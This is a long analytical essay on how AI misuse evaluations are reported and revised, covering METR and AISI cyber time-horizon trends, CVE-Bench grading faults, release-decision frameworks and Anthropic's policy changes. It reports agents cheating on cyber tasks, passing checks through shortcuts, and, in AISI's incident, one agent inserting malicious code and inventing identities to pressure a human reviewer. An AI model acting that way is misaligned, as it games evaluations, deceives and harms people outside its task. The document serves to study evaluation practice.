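The sentence uses a test score to claim that the risk is zero, which no test could show. Experts are also the wrong comparison if the likely misuser is an amateur, since a model can be less knowledgeable than a virologist and still far more knowledgeable than the person asking. The claim that the model scored below the experts may also be false, depending on how refusals are counted. For example, if the model answered 38 of 100 questions correctly and refused 10 others, counting refusals as correct would raise its score from 38% to 48%, above an expert average of 45%.

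A full qualified conclusion might read:

> Between 2 and 6 November 2026 we tested version 1.3 of the model to learn whether it could help a biology graduate with no virology experience, ordinary laboratory equipment and six months to recreate a known virus. The developer switched off the model's biological content filters, but the model could still refuse. It correctly answered 38 of 100 written questions about failed virology experiments (95% interval for similar questions: 28–48%). It refused another 10, so the score could be as high as 48% without refusals. Twelve virologists averaged 45%. Two evaluators spent a week improving the prompts and gave the model web search. They did not train it further, and we doubt that the graduate could. The questions require skills similar to those the graduate would need, but they do not test whether he could carry out the advice in a laboratory, obtain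 the materials or avoid detection. We estimate a 15% chance that the model would at least double his chance of success. This is the median of five evaluators' estimates, which ranged from 5% to 35%. We have low confidence in this estimate because nobody has compared scores on this test with laboratory results. We would raise it if a version without refusals scored above 45% or a laboratory trial showed a clear benefit, and lower it if a trial ruled out a doubling. The conclusion expires on 30 April 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, its refusals or its tools.

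The conclusion covers only uplift, not total risk, because the evaluators have no estimate of how many graduates would try or how many people a successful attempt would harm. The 15% is the easiest figure to dispute because it is the evaluators' judgement. But a critic can now say which evidence should change it and by how much, which nobody could do with the claim "no biological risk".

A decision-maker with two minutes needs something shorter:

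> There is about a 15% chance that this version of the model would at least double a biology graduate's chance of recreating a known virus. We have low confidence in that figure because it comes from a written test rather than laboratory work, so we would not rely on it after April 2027 or for a version that refuses less.

The summary follows the intelligence analysts' rule by giving likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. It leaves out the score, which would mean little to someone who hasn't seen the questions. It keeps the expiry date because a short summary is likely to circulate long after people have forgotten the full text.

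### Boilerplate and hazardous detail

Sceptics of such reporting expect the caveats to become boilerplate that readers skip, and this has already begun. OpenAI's card for o3 states that "evaluations represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". That is normally true of every test of every model, so it doesn't help readers decide which results to trust less.

If a caveat would fit unchanged into a report on a different model, the evaluator should replace it with facts from this test. For example, "better elicitation might raise the score" could become "doubling the token budget added six points, and the score was still rising". A falsification condition is harder to turn into boilerplate because it specifies a result that a later test can produce. Reuel and colleagues reduce the burden on writers with software that fills in most of the record from existing databases, since evaluators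 have rarely kept up with forms that they had to complete by hand. The software can collect settings and scores, but someone who understands the threat still has to explain how the test relates to misuse.

The objection still has some force. A company's lawyers may prefer many vague caveats to a single precise but embarrassing one, and a checklist that counts items rewards length. Evaluators would serve readers better by first stating the weakness most likely to overturn the conclusion.

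The other worry is that full reporting could help an attacker. A sample question may point to a dangerous pathogen, and a detailed account of elicitation may teach someone to get past refusals. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the system card. For sample questions, Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the most sensitive words, such as the pathogen's name, as OpenAI did in an earlier study.

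When two pandemic scientists used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for new threats, OpenAI kept their findings within the testing group and published only their overall verdict that the model was weak at the task. OpenAI was right to withhold the ideas, but it could safely publish how many hours the scientists spent, how many prompts they tried and what they would have counted as a novel threat. Readers need these facts to judge how strongly the test supports the verdict.

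Most of a qualified conclusion is safe to publish, because the version, date, number of questions, interval and expiry conditions would give an attacker almost no help. Secrecy is justified mainly for test items, grading keys and elicitation methods that work, and this is where a statement from an independent body matters most. The statement is only as reliable as the body making it, which needs access to the full records and freedom to publish an unfavourable view. Reed and colleagues note that developers also have commercial reasons to hide elicitation methods. Readers can't tell whether a detail was withheld for commercial or safety reasons unless the developer gives the reason for each omission.

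## How to revise evaluations and past conclusions

A qualified conclusion comes with an expiry date and a list of results that would change it. When the date arrives or one of those results appears, the evaluator has to make separate decisions about the test and the conclusion.

Suppose an evaluator tested whether a model could break into a copy of a dental practice's network. She can *re-run* the test by having a model attempt it again, perhaps with better tools. She can *re-score* it by changing how she grades or analyses the recorded attempts. This takes far fewer resources than re-running the test, but works only if she saved the full logs. She can *replace* the test with a better one for the same ability. Or she can *retire* it, meaning she stops using it, whether or not she has a replacement.

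None of these steps corrects what she has already published. For that, she has to *restate* the conclusion, which means telling readers that an earlier claim about a model was wrong or no longer holds. A change to a test doesn't always require this. If a stricter grading rule lowers a score from 14% to 12% and the threshold is 50%, the conclusion stands. She may also have to restate a conclusion when her scores are still correct. For example, if she concluded that the model was little help to a gang with no programmer, and the police find that such gangs now recruit programmers, her conclusion no longer covers the gangs that matter.

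### Events that call for revision

| Event | What to do with the test | What happens to the past conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Add harder tasks or replace it | Scores near the top become lower bounds, and conclusions about weaker models stand |
| An error in the test | Correct it, then re-score, or re-run if the error changed what the model could do | Restate it if the corrected result crosses a threshold or falls outside the published range |
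| Better elicitation | Re-run with the new tools or budget | A rule-out lapses until the re-run, and a demonstrated ability stands |
| Leaked items | Drop them and re-score, or replace the test if too few remain | Conclusions about models trained before the leak stand |
| A new threat profile | Keep the test only if it still resembles the harm | Restate it, even if no score has changed |
| Real misuse that contradicts the result | Find out why the test missed it | Withdraw a rule-out, or revise a probability |

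Tests can saturate within weeks. In January 2026, the non-profit METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already calls the larger set "nearly saturated". Evaluators who wait for saturation before writing a replacement will have no usable test in the meantime, so they should start while the best models still fail many of the hardest tasks.

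Evaluators can find many errors by looking for results that make no sense. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular tests of AI agents and found grading faults in seven and set-up faults in seven. One of the tests, τ-bench, includes airline bookings that the agent should recognise as impossible to change. An agent passed these tasks if it left the bookings alone, so one that did nothing scored 38%, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. A misuse evaluator can easily run the same do-nothing check on her own test.

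A test can also break after publication. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary software, including live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that later changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section, so that section understated one agent's performance by 28 percentage points.

Other errors, such as cheating, can be found only in the logs. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR uses both software and manual checks to look for cheating in its runs, and several people review the suspicious runs before it finalizes the scores.

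When elicitation improves, evaluators may need to re-run only some evaluations. According to AISI, extra computing budget rarely changed results on cyber tasks until late 2025, because many models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. From November 2025, new models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. Evaluators had little reason to re-run older models whose results had stopped improving with more compute, but they could no longer rely on tests under the old limits to rule out a capability in a newer model.

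When some items may have leaked, the evaluator can compare scores with and without them. Of METR's 228 tasks, 34 are public, and leaving them out changed most models' time horizons by only 5–10%. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped much more, but almost entirely because of a few public tasks in AI research, a kind of work that model does well anyway. A lower score without the public items is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model had seen the answers.

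A real incident can refute the claim that a model cannot do something, but it only shifts an estimate such as "a 15% chance". Before revising either, the evaluator has to find out which version of the model the attackers used, with what tools, and how much of the work humans did. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, is weak evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol because an unreleased model was also involved.

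### The UK institute's cyber trend

The UK AI Security Institute has revised one of its best-known findings on misuse twice in eight months. The finding concerns how fast models are improving at cyber tasks, which AISI measures in four steps:

1. It gives each task in its "narrow" set a length, which is the time a cybersecurity expert would need. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
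2. It runs a model on the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens for each.
3. It uses the success rates to estimate the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. This is the model's cyber time horizon.
4. It fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date and calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes. The tasks cover skills such as exploiting websites and working out what a program does without its source code. They are self-contained and test only some of the abilities a real attack requires.

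| Date | What AISI found |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The horizon doubles every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success |
| February 2026 | It has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are far above both trends |
| July 2026 | For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens |

The first two estimates differ greatly. In a year, a 16-minute horizon grows to about 45 minutes if it doubles every 8 months, and to about 94 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months. AISI presents the change as an acceleration, not as the correction of a mistake. But the starting date also affects the estimate. The February estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering, and an earlier start would include slower years.

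AISI checked whether the February estimate depended on any one model. When it left out a single model, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The full uncertainty is wider, because this check doesn't account for the choice of tasks or errors in their lengths. AISI also calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's software tasks. This is useful support because METR uses different tasks, but both organisations estimated the lengths of many of their longest tasks, so their results could share an error.

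By May the test was nearly too easy for the best models. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. To estimate a model's horizon, the evaluator needs tasks long enough for the model to start failing, and this test had almost none. The estimates for both models therefore had very high upper limits.

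AISI was right not to publish a third doubling time, because one calculated from models at the top of the scale would have depended largely on the curve's assumed shape. It wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. It also said the evidence could not show how the pace would change, when AI would reach any particular threshold, or how well these abilities would work against defended systems in the real world.

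The token limit is harder to defend. AISI kept it at 2.5 million so that it could compare new models with old ones, and because without a limit the success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. But newer models gain more from a large budget, so a fixed low limit shortens their measured horizons more. In July, AISI found that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and made the trend for the past year's models about 60% steeper. At that ratio, a doubling time of five months would become about three.

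The 4.7-month figure therefore remains a fair summary of how fast models improved under one low budget, but someone planning defences against a well-funded attacker should expect faster improvement. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is working on a rule for how large a budget has to be before a score is informative.

### METR's correction of March 2026

AISI's revisions came mainly from new models and new test conditions. METR had to revise its time horizons for software tasks, which do not measure misuse, because of a mistake in its own calculation. For each AI model, METR fits this curve:

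p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon at 50% success, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software was meant to find the h and β that best fitted the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the software also applied a penalty that grew with β². Such a penalty, called *regularization*, is used to stop a curve from following random noise, but here it made every curve a little too flat.

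Flattening the curve lengthens the horizons of strong models and shortens those of weak ones. In an invented example, a strong model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take 2.5 hours. With β = 1, its horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time) is 10 hours. If the penalty lowers β to 0.9 and the curve still passes through the same point, the horizon rises to 11.7 hours. For a weak model that succeeds at 20% of 40-minute tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from 10 minutes to 8.6. The mistake therefore made the progress from weak to strong models look larger than it was.

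METR removed the penalty's effect on 3 March 2026. The time horizons of recent models at 50% success fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less. Horizons at 80% success generally rose. METR could re-score the existing attempts without running any model again. Re-scoring the earlier models also mattered, because their results had errors too, though smaller ones.

The correction did not overturn METR's main finding of rapid growth. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut sets a model back by less than six weeks. The mistake led METR to look for others, and it found a larger possible problem. Its analysis suggests that about one in five of its estimated task lengths is off by more than a factor of four. Allowing for such errors might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. METR left the published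 figures unchanged, which is reasonable when the size of an error is so uncertain, as long as readers are told about the possible error.

### The repair of CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench is closer to misuse. It has an AI agent attack copies of web applications with known real-world flaws, and automatically checks whether the agent has caused one of several kinds of damage. Zhu and colleagues reviewed it with a checklist they had written for agent benchmarks and found two faults.

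One fault was in how CVE-Bench scored time-based SQL injection, an attack on databases. The attacker can't read the database directly, so she sends it a command to pause if, say, the first letter of a password is "a". If the reply comes late, she has learned the letter. CVE-Bench counted the attack as a success whenever the pause command, SLEEP, appeared in the database's log. But the log can include commands the database never ran, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. This overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points, the equivalent of 13 of the benchmark's 40 tasks.

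The other fault was in how CVE-Bench scored attempts to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. It checked only whether something had contacted the server. In trial runs, agents passed this test so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that the agents were on the same internal network as the server and could contact it themselves, without attacking the application. After the researchers blocked that route, success rates fell by 10%.

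An evaluator with complete database logs could re-score old attempts at the database attack by checking whether the pause had really happened. For the forbidden server, she would have to re-run the test to find out whether an agent that took the shortcut can manage the real attack when forced to try.

Old scores can stay in circulation after a benchmark's repairs are published. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents that improve themselves, reports that version 2.0 of the benchmark included the repairs. Version 2.1.0 then made one kind of success harder by requiring the agent to run its own code on the target instead of just uploading a file. Yet in February 2026 OpenAI reported a score of 90% on version 1.0 in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, using 34 of the 40 tasks. The best scores in the benchmark's original paper, eleven months earlier, were around 10%. Models had certainly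 improved a great deal, but the 80-point gap is not a measure of progress because the agents' software and the choice of tasks also differed.

### How to link an old test to a new one

Changing a test can create a false trend even if both versions are sound. Suppose the old test has 80 short tasks and 20 long ones, and the new test has 40 short and 60 long. A January model solves 80% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, and a July model solves 90% and 45%. The January model scores 70% on the old test and the July model scores 63% on the new one, so performance appears to fall even though the July model is better at both kinds of task.

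| | January model | July model |
|---|---|---|
| Old test | 70% | 81% |
| New test | 50% | 63% |

If the evaluator ran only the old test in January and only the new one in July, she would report a fall from 70% to 63%, even though ability rose by 11 points on the old test and 13 on the new one. She can see this rise only by running both tests on both the January and July models.

One model is too few to convert scores between two tests, because the tests may not rank models in the same order. AISI found that an open-weight model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on its narrow cyber tasks, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on its simulated company networks. An evaluator who converted narrow-task scores to network scores using Opus 4.6 alone would have overestimated the open-weight model's performance on the networks. If several models give clearly different conversions, the tests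 measure different abilities, and the evaluator should publish two separate series.

The evaluator can also link the two versions by keeping some items in both. In NIST's equation, a model's chance of success depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty. The shared items fix the scale, so the evaluator can place the new items on it and compare models tested on different versions. The shared items have to be of medium difficulty, because items that every model passes don't show which model is better. They also have to stay secret longer than the rest, since a leak would make every later model look better.

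Evaluators should also run new tests on older models. When AISI published results in December for its hardest simulated network, it included the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time. Without that result, readers couldn't have told whether the newer models got perfect scores because they were more capable or because the network was easy. Re-testing requires developers to keep old versions available and evaluators to record the tools and settings they used. If a model is no longer available, evaluators can still re-score its saved attempts, but they can't find out how it would have done on new tasks.

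Version notes let readers see which scores can be compared. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new measurements, offers the original series and the current one separately, links to the data and analysis code, and lists dated changes, including the March correction. In an entry for 8 May 2026, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. When it enlarged the task set, METR also reported that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. Version notes for misuse tests should also list the published conclusions that each change affects, which METR's log does not do.

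### When safety requires a less realistic test

In July 2026, AISI was doing this kind of linking. It ran seven models on an existing simulated network and a new one, 122 runs in all, to compare the two networks. It allowed the models to use the open internet, because a human attacker would have it, and had the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that agents took harmful actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the human reviewer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

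AISI judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, but admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Test conditions, like scores, therefore need a review date. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, and on 1 October its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume, with tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests. Staff now have to justify internet access in each case instead of granting it by default.

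The restrictions were necessary, but they make new scores harder to compare with old ones. With open access, a model could download tools that any attacker would use, so losing those tools may lower its score and understate the risk. It could also look up answers or bypass the task, and preventing this may lower its score by removing successes that should never have counted. A reader could not tell from a fall in the score after October which of these had caused it.

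AISI could partly separate them by giving models copies of common tools and public documents inside the closed network. Running the same models under both sets of conditions is the usual way to link the series, but it would mean giving the strongest models open internet access again. Using older, weaker models would be safer, but their results might understate the effect, because newer models may benefit more from internet access, as they do from a larger computing budget. For the strongest models, AISI should probably start a new series and mark the break.

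The comparison of the two networks also became less reliable because, in some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its limits. Failures in these runs are weak evidence of how hard the networks are, so AISI would have to exclude or repeat those runs. The pause also left a gap of about two months in the riskiest tests. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the cyber time horizon grows by about a third over such a gap.

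### Whether developers could revise tests to suit themselves

A developer that is free to revise its tests can keep revising them until it likes the results. OpenAI changed its tests for the Critical level in biology and then concluded that Astra was below that level. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the tests to get that answer, but outsiders can do little to check.

Corrections can bias a result even if each one is justified. Suppose a test has ten grading faults, five that count failed attacks as successes and five that count successful attacks as failures. A developer that searches for faults only after an alarming score will probably look through the recorded successes, find the five failed attacks among them and lower the score. The corrected score is further from the truth than the original, in which the two kinds of fault roughly cancelled out.

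The best protection is to fix the rules for revision before anyone sees the results. A developer could commit itself to the following:

- It looks for errors just as hard after a reassuring result as after an alarming one.
- It sets the threshold for a new test before running the new model on it.
- It keeps running the old test alongside the new one for at least one more model.
- It publishes the score before and after every correction, with the reason.
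- If a revision would lower a model's risk classification, it waits for an outside reviewer to agree.

The last rule is deliberately lopsided because wrongly lowering a classification could expose the public to serious harm, while wrongly keeping it mostly reduces the developer's sales. The rule would also discourage some honest corrections, which is acceptable if the reviewer answers quickly.

Such rules can't anticipate every fault. METR, for example, couldn't have written a rule about a penalty that it didn't know was distorting the curves. But a rule can still specify in advance who must be told about a fault and how soon, much as the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to update their reports to the AI Office.

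Outside review deals better with surprises. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the effect of the CVE-Bench repair, and anyone can repeat METR's corrected calculation from its published data. AISI intends to have METR review the July incident and is auditing its own past evaluations for similar behaviour. But reviewers who need the model itself depend on the developer for access. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, and noted that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. AISI did publish results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so it had not lost all access. Still, an institute that tests only some models can't maintain a reliable trend, and it can't check a developer's revised score for a model it has never run. A developer that wants outsiders to believe its revisions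 should therefore also commit in advance to giving reviewers access for re-tests, including to older versions.

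## How decisions should be made on immature measurements

Developers have to make release decisions before better tests exist. On 9 September 2024, two organisations sent NIST comments on the first draft of AI 800-1. Both welcomed the draft's statement that misuse risk is hard to measure and asked NIST to stress the point more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concluded that developers may have to keep powerful models from wide release, while the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group of nearly 400 companies, concluded that NIST should ask developers only for what is technically feasible.

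People can therefore agree that the measurements are immature and still disagree about what to do. Four positions have emerged.

### Withhold wide release

MIRI (2024) argues that evaluations are so uncertain that they may not usefully inform decisions, now or for the foreseeable future. It warns against taking this uncertainty as a sign of safety, because if evaluators underestimate a model's abilities, the harm from releasing it could outweigh the benefits. Wide release may therefore be inappropriate when evaluators can't establish the limits of what a powerful model can do.

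MIRI does not oppose every release, but it suggests that developers host powerful models on their own servers, where they can withdraw them, instead of publishing the parameters. It also wants outsiders to review the level of risk a developer accepts, and gives as an example limit a 1 in 1,000 chance that a release kills more than 1,000 people. MIRI admits that nobody has a good way to tell whether a model exceeds such a limit, so for the most severe risks it would require an *affirmative safety case*, which is an independently assessed argument, backed by evidence, that the release is safe.

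Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also asked NIST to recommend safety cases. They preferred to include capability thresholds, each tied to adequate safeguards, but advised against deciding on a release by comparing an estimated risk with a limit.

One objection to MIRI's rule is that it would block nearly every powerful model, because tests almost never establish an upper bound on what a model can do. A safety case may instead rest on safeguards and restricted access, but this works only for hosted models, since users can remove the safeguards from a downloadable one. The rule also requires someone to decide which models are "powerful", probably using the same doubtful tests.

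### Apply safeguards until tests rule the capability out

Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned this way when they made their precautionary classifications in biology. The position assumes that developers should have to show that the risk is low. It also assumes that safeguards are not too burdensome and that developers can relax them if later tests are reassuring. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either, but the company applied the safeguards and found the burden reasonable.

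Because tests rarely rule anything out, a temporary precaution may become permanent. Legitimate users then bear much of the burden, for example when a filter blocks a vaccine researcher's question. Karnofsky (2026), who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledges such false alarms in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He is unsure whether making Anthropic's models hard to trick on these topics was worth the effort.

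Developers can reduce the burden of the filters by exempting trusted users, as Anthropic does. This works well while the safeguards are easy to adopt, but it doesn't help if the next level of protection would require a company to stop developing models for years.

### Ask for evidence of marginal risk first

SIIA (2024) says that much of what NIST recommends lacks technical guidance, and asks NIST to label such practices "aspirational". NIST's guidance is voluntary, but legislators have begun to write it into law, as in Colorado, so a company might one day be legally required to do something nobody knows how to do. Abbate and Lekas, two SIIA staff members, add that unrealistic expectations could make the guidelines less effective.

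SIIA is especially worried about how the draft would affect open models. The draft told developers not to widen access until they had adequately managed the risk. SIIA expects people to read this as a demand for zero risk, which no developer of an open model could meet. SIIA favours assessing marginal risk, so that open models don't face stricter rules than alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024) similarly asks NIST to affirm that its guidance should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk".

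Other critics shared only part of this position. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) called the draft's way of assessing risk overly restrictive. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), ask NIST to treat open and closed models separately, distinguish predictable risks from those that depend on context, cover networks of AI agents, and include a way to report incidents. None of these requests would require anyone to prove marginal risk before imposing a burden.

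Evidence of marginal risk may be impossible to get in time. Even Active Site's laboratory trial was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success. A rule that requires such evidence will therefore usually favour release, whatever the true risk. SIIA's best reply is that NIST should prioritise measurement science, which SIIA also requested, instead of imposing duties that may protect no one. This reply is convincing for fraud, where victims report losses within months, but much weaker for a pandemic, because the first clear evidence might be an outbreak.

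### Combine weak measurements with monitoring and staged release

NIST's second draft treats release as a series of steps. A developer can first give a model to a small audience, such as cybersecurity professionals who fix the flaws it finds, and then gradually widen access. The developer can also host the model for a while before publishing its parameters. At each step, the developer combines test results with what it has learned from monitoring and leaves a margin of safety, which NIST says should be larger for harms that are more severe or less certain.

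This approach assumes that several weak measurements are more informative together than separately, and that early misuse will give enough warning to prevent something worse. Neither is always true. Five written biology tests may all fail to measure whether a novice can do the lab work. A month without misuse by cybersecurity professionals shows little about what an extortion gang would do. A developer also cannot monitor copies of a model that people run on their own computers.

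Monitoring also intrudes on users. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, argues that the search for misuse does not justify indiscriminate access to people's conversations. It recommends methods that show the developer only anonymous, aggregated prompts. These methods might detect a surge in fraud but miss one careful user planning a poisoning.

NIST's approach at least produces new evidence about how people use the model and lets the developer stop before the next step. This is an advantage only if the developer decides beforehand what evidence would make it stop. Otherwise, the developer will treat each uneventful step as a reason to take the next one.

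### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about how much harm a false alarm does. For a hosted model, a false alarm may mean that a filter inconveniences some biologists. A false alarm that keeps a model from the public altogether also prevents the research, competition and better defences that the model would have made possible. SIIA emphasises those losses, while MIRI emphasises the harm from a model that evaluators underestimated.

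Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. MIRI and NIST treat this as a reason to try hosted access first, while SIIA treats it as a reason to expect less of open developers, who have less control over how people use their models. MIRI and NIST have the better argument when a model is clearly more capable than those already available, because a developer that will lose control later needs to take more care beforehand. But if people can already download equally capable models, withholding another one prevents little harm.

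When tests are weak, the burden of proof often decides the outcome. An inconclusive test leads to more safeguards if the developer has to show that a model is safe, and fewer if the government has to show that it is dangerous. The first two positions put the burden on the developer, and the third puts it on whoever wants the restriction. NIST's guidance doesn't settle who bears the burden, since it leaves developers to decide how much risk they will tolerate.

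All of this would matter less if measurement improved quickly, because a six-month restriction or exemption does limited damage if a decisive test follows. But laboratory trials in biology have so far lagged behind new models. If that continues, a temporary rule may last for years.

### A worked decision

Suppose that safeguards for a hosted model cost 1 unit and would avert a loss of 100 units. Let p be the probability that the model, without safeguards, causes that loss. The safeguards are worth their cost if:

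p × 100 > 1, which means p > 1%

Suppose the tests leave p somewhere between 0.2% and 5%. At 0.2%, the safeguards avert an expected loss of 0.2 units, so applying them wastes 0.8. At 5%, they avert 5 units, so leaving them out loses a net 4. Wrongly leaving them out therefore loses five times as much as wrongly applying them. If p must be one of these two values, the safeguards are worth applying whenever the chance of the higher value exceeds one in six (0.8 ÷ 4.8).

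The table applies each position to these numbers. The recommendations are inferences from the positions, since none of the organisations considered this example.

| Position | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold wide release | Don't publish the parameters, and host the model only with a convincing safety case | p could be 5%. If the loss means more than 1,000 deaths, even 0.2% is above MIRI's example limit of 0.1% |
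| Safeguards until ruled out | Apply the safeguards until tests show that p is below 1% | The tests have not excluded 5% |
| Evidence of marginal risk first | Don't require the safeguards yet | The tests have not shown that p is above 1% |
| Combine weak measurements | Apply the safeguards, start with a small audience and keep measuring | The range is wide, so the margin of safety should be too |

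Whether to run another test depends on how likely it is to change the decision. Suppose the evaluators think there is a 25% chance that p is 5% and a 75% chance that it is 0.2%. The average is 1.4%, so without another test they should apply the safeguards and accept a loss of 1 unit. A perfect test would let them drop the safeguards in the 75% of cases where p is low, and the expected loss in those cases would be 0.2 units. The overall expected loss would fall to 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40 units, so no test is worth more than 0.60 units.

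Real tests are worth less. The two imperfect tests below wrongly signal a high risk in 10% of low-risk cases.

| Test | Expected cost with the test | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a high risk 50% of the time | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Detects a high risk 90% of the time | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Perfect | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The 50% test is almost worthless because a reassuring result lowers the average probability only from 1.4% to 0.95%, just under the 1% threshold. Delay also reduces a test's value. If a newer model will replace this one after a year, and the better test takes six months with the safeguards on, the developer can save money only in the remaining six months, so the test is worth about 0.22 units. Delaying the release while the test runs would gain nothing, since in this example the safeguards already prevent the loss.

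The same test can be worth waiting for when the model is downloadable. Suppose users can remove the safeguards, and publishing the parameters brings 2 units of benefit beyond those of hosting the model. Publishing now has an expected gain of 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 units. If the developer first runs the 90% test and publishes only after a reassuring result, the expected gain is 1.14 units. Waiting is worthwhile if the test and the delay together reduce that gain by less than the difference, 0.54 units, even though publishing immediately also has a positive expected gain.

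The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. If the safeguards prevented only half the loss, they would be worth applying only at a probability above 2%, so the evaluators should not apply them at an average of 1.4%. The 25% is also a judgement rather than a test result. A calculation based on averages treats a 1% chance of losing 100 units as no worse than a certain loss of 1, which many people would reject if the 100-unit loss were a pandemic.

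### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's experience shows that a company that ties large consequences to immature tests may later withdraw them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, made "if-then" commitments to apply certain safeguards if a model reached a certain capability. The company also implied that it would pause development if it could not implement adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that implied promise.

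When it announced the change, Anthropic wrote that the science of evaluation could not provide "dispositive answers". Some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had crossed them. It called its inconclusive results in biology a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The policy therefore recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety instead of following a fixed list of tests and safeguards.

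Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. But it changed strong security against state-backed thieves from a future commitment, as the old policy had presented it, to a recommendation for the whole industry. In place of the old promises, it now publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of non-binding goals and, every three to six months, a "Risk Report" on the overall danger from its models.

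Its main stated reason is that one company cannot keep the world safe alone. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advances. The highest level of security might also be impossible without government help. The ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Karnofsky also gives a reason that concerns measurement. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have been forced to pause if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked those capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements. Such pressure can decide the result when a test is ambiguous. Removing the automatic pause should make it easier to reach an honest finding, but it also means that the company has to do less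 in response.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, object that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Other companies may weaken their promises without copying the new reports. Some people have lost trust in Anthropic because it let them believe the old promise was binding. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", though a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones.

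Williams and Freund also complain that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. This is a particular problem for misuse, because version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can greatly speed up AI research. A model that was dangerous only because it could help people make biological weapons would not trigger that requirement. Since April, however, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, according to Anthropic's change log (2026).

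Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. Karnofsky adds that a pause based on ambiguous evidence would probably look like a false alarm and persuade nobody. Both arguments support dropping a promise to pause even if other developers don't, but they don't explain why outside review should be so limited.

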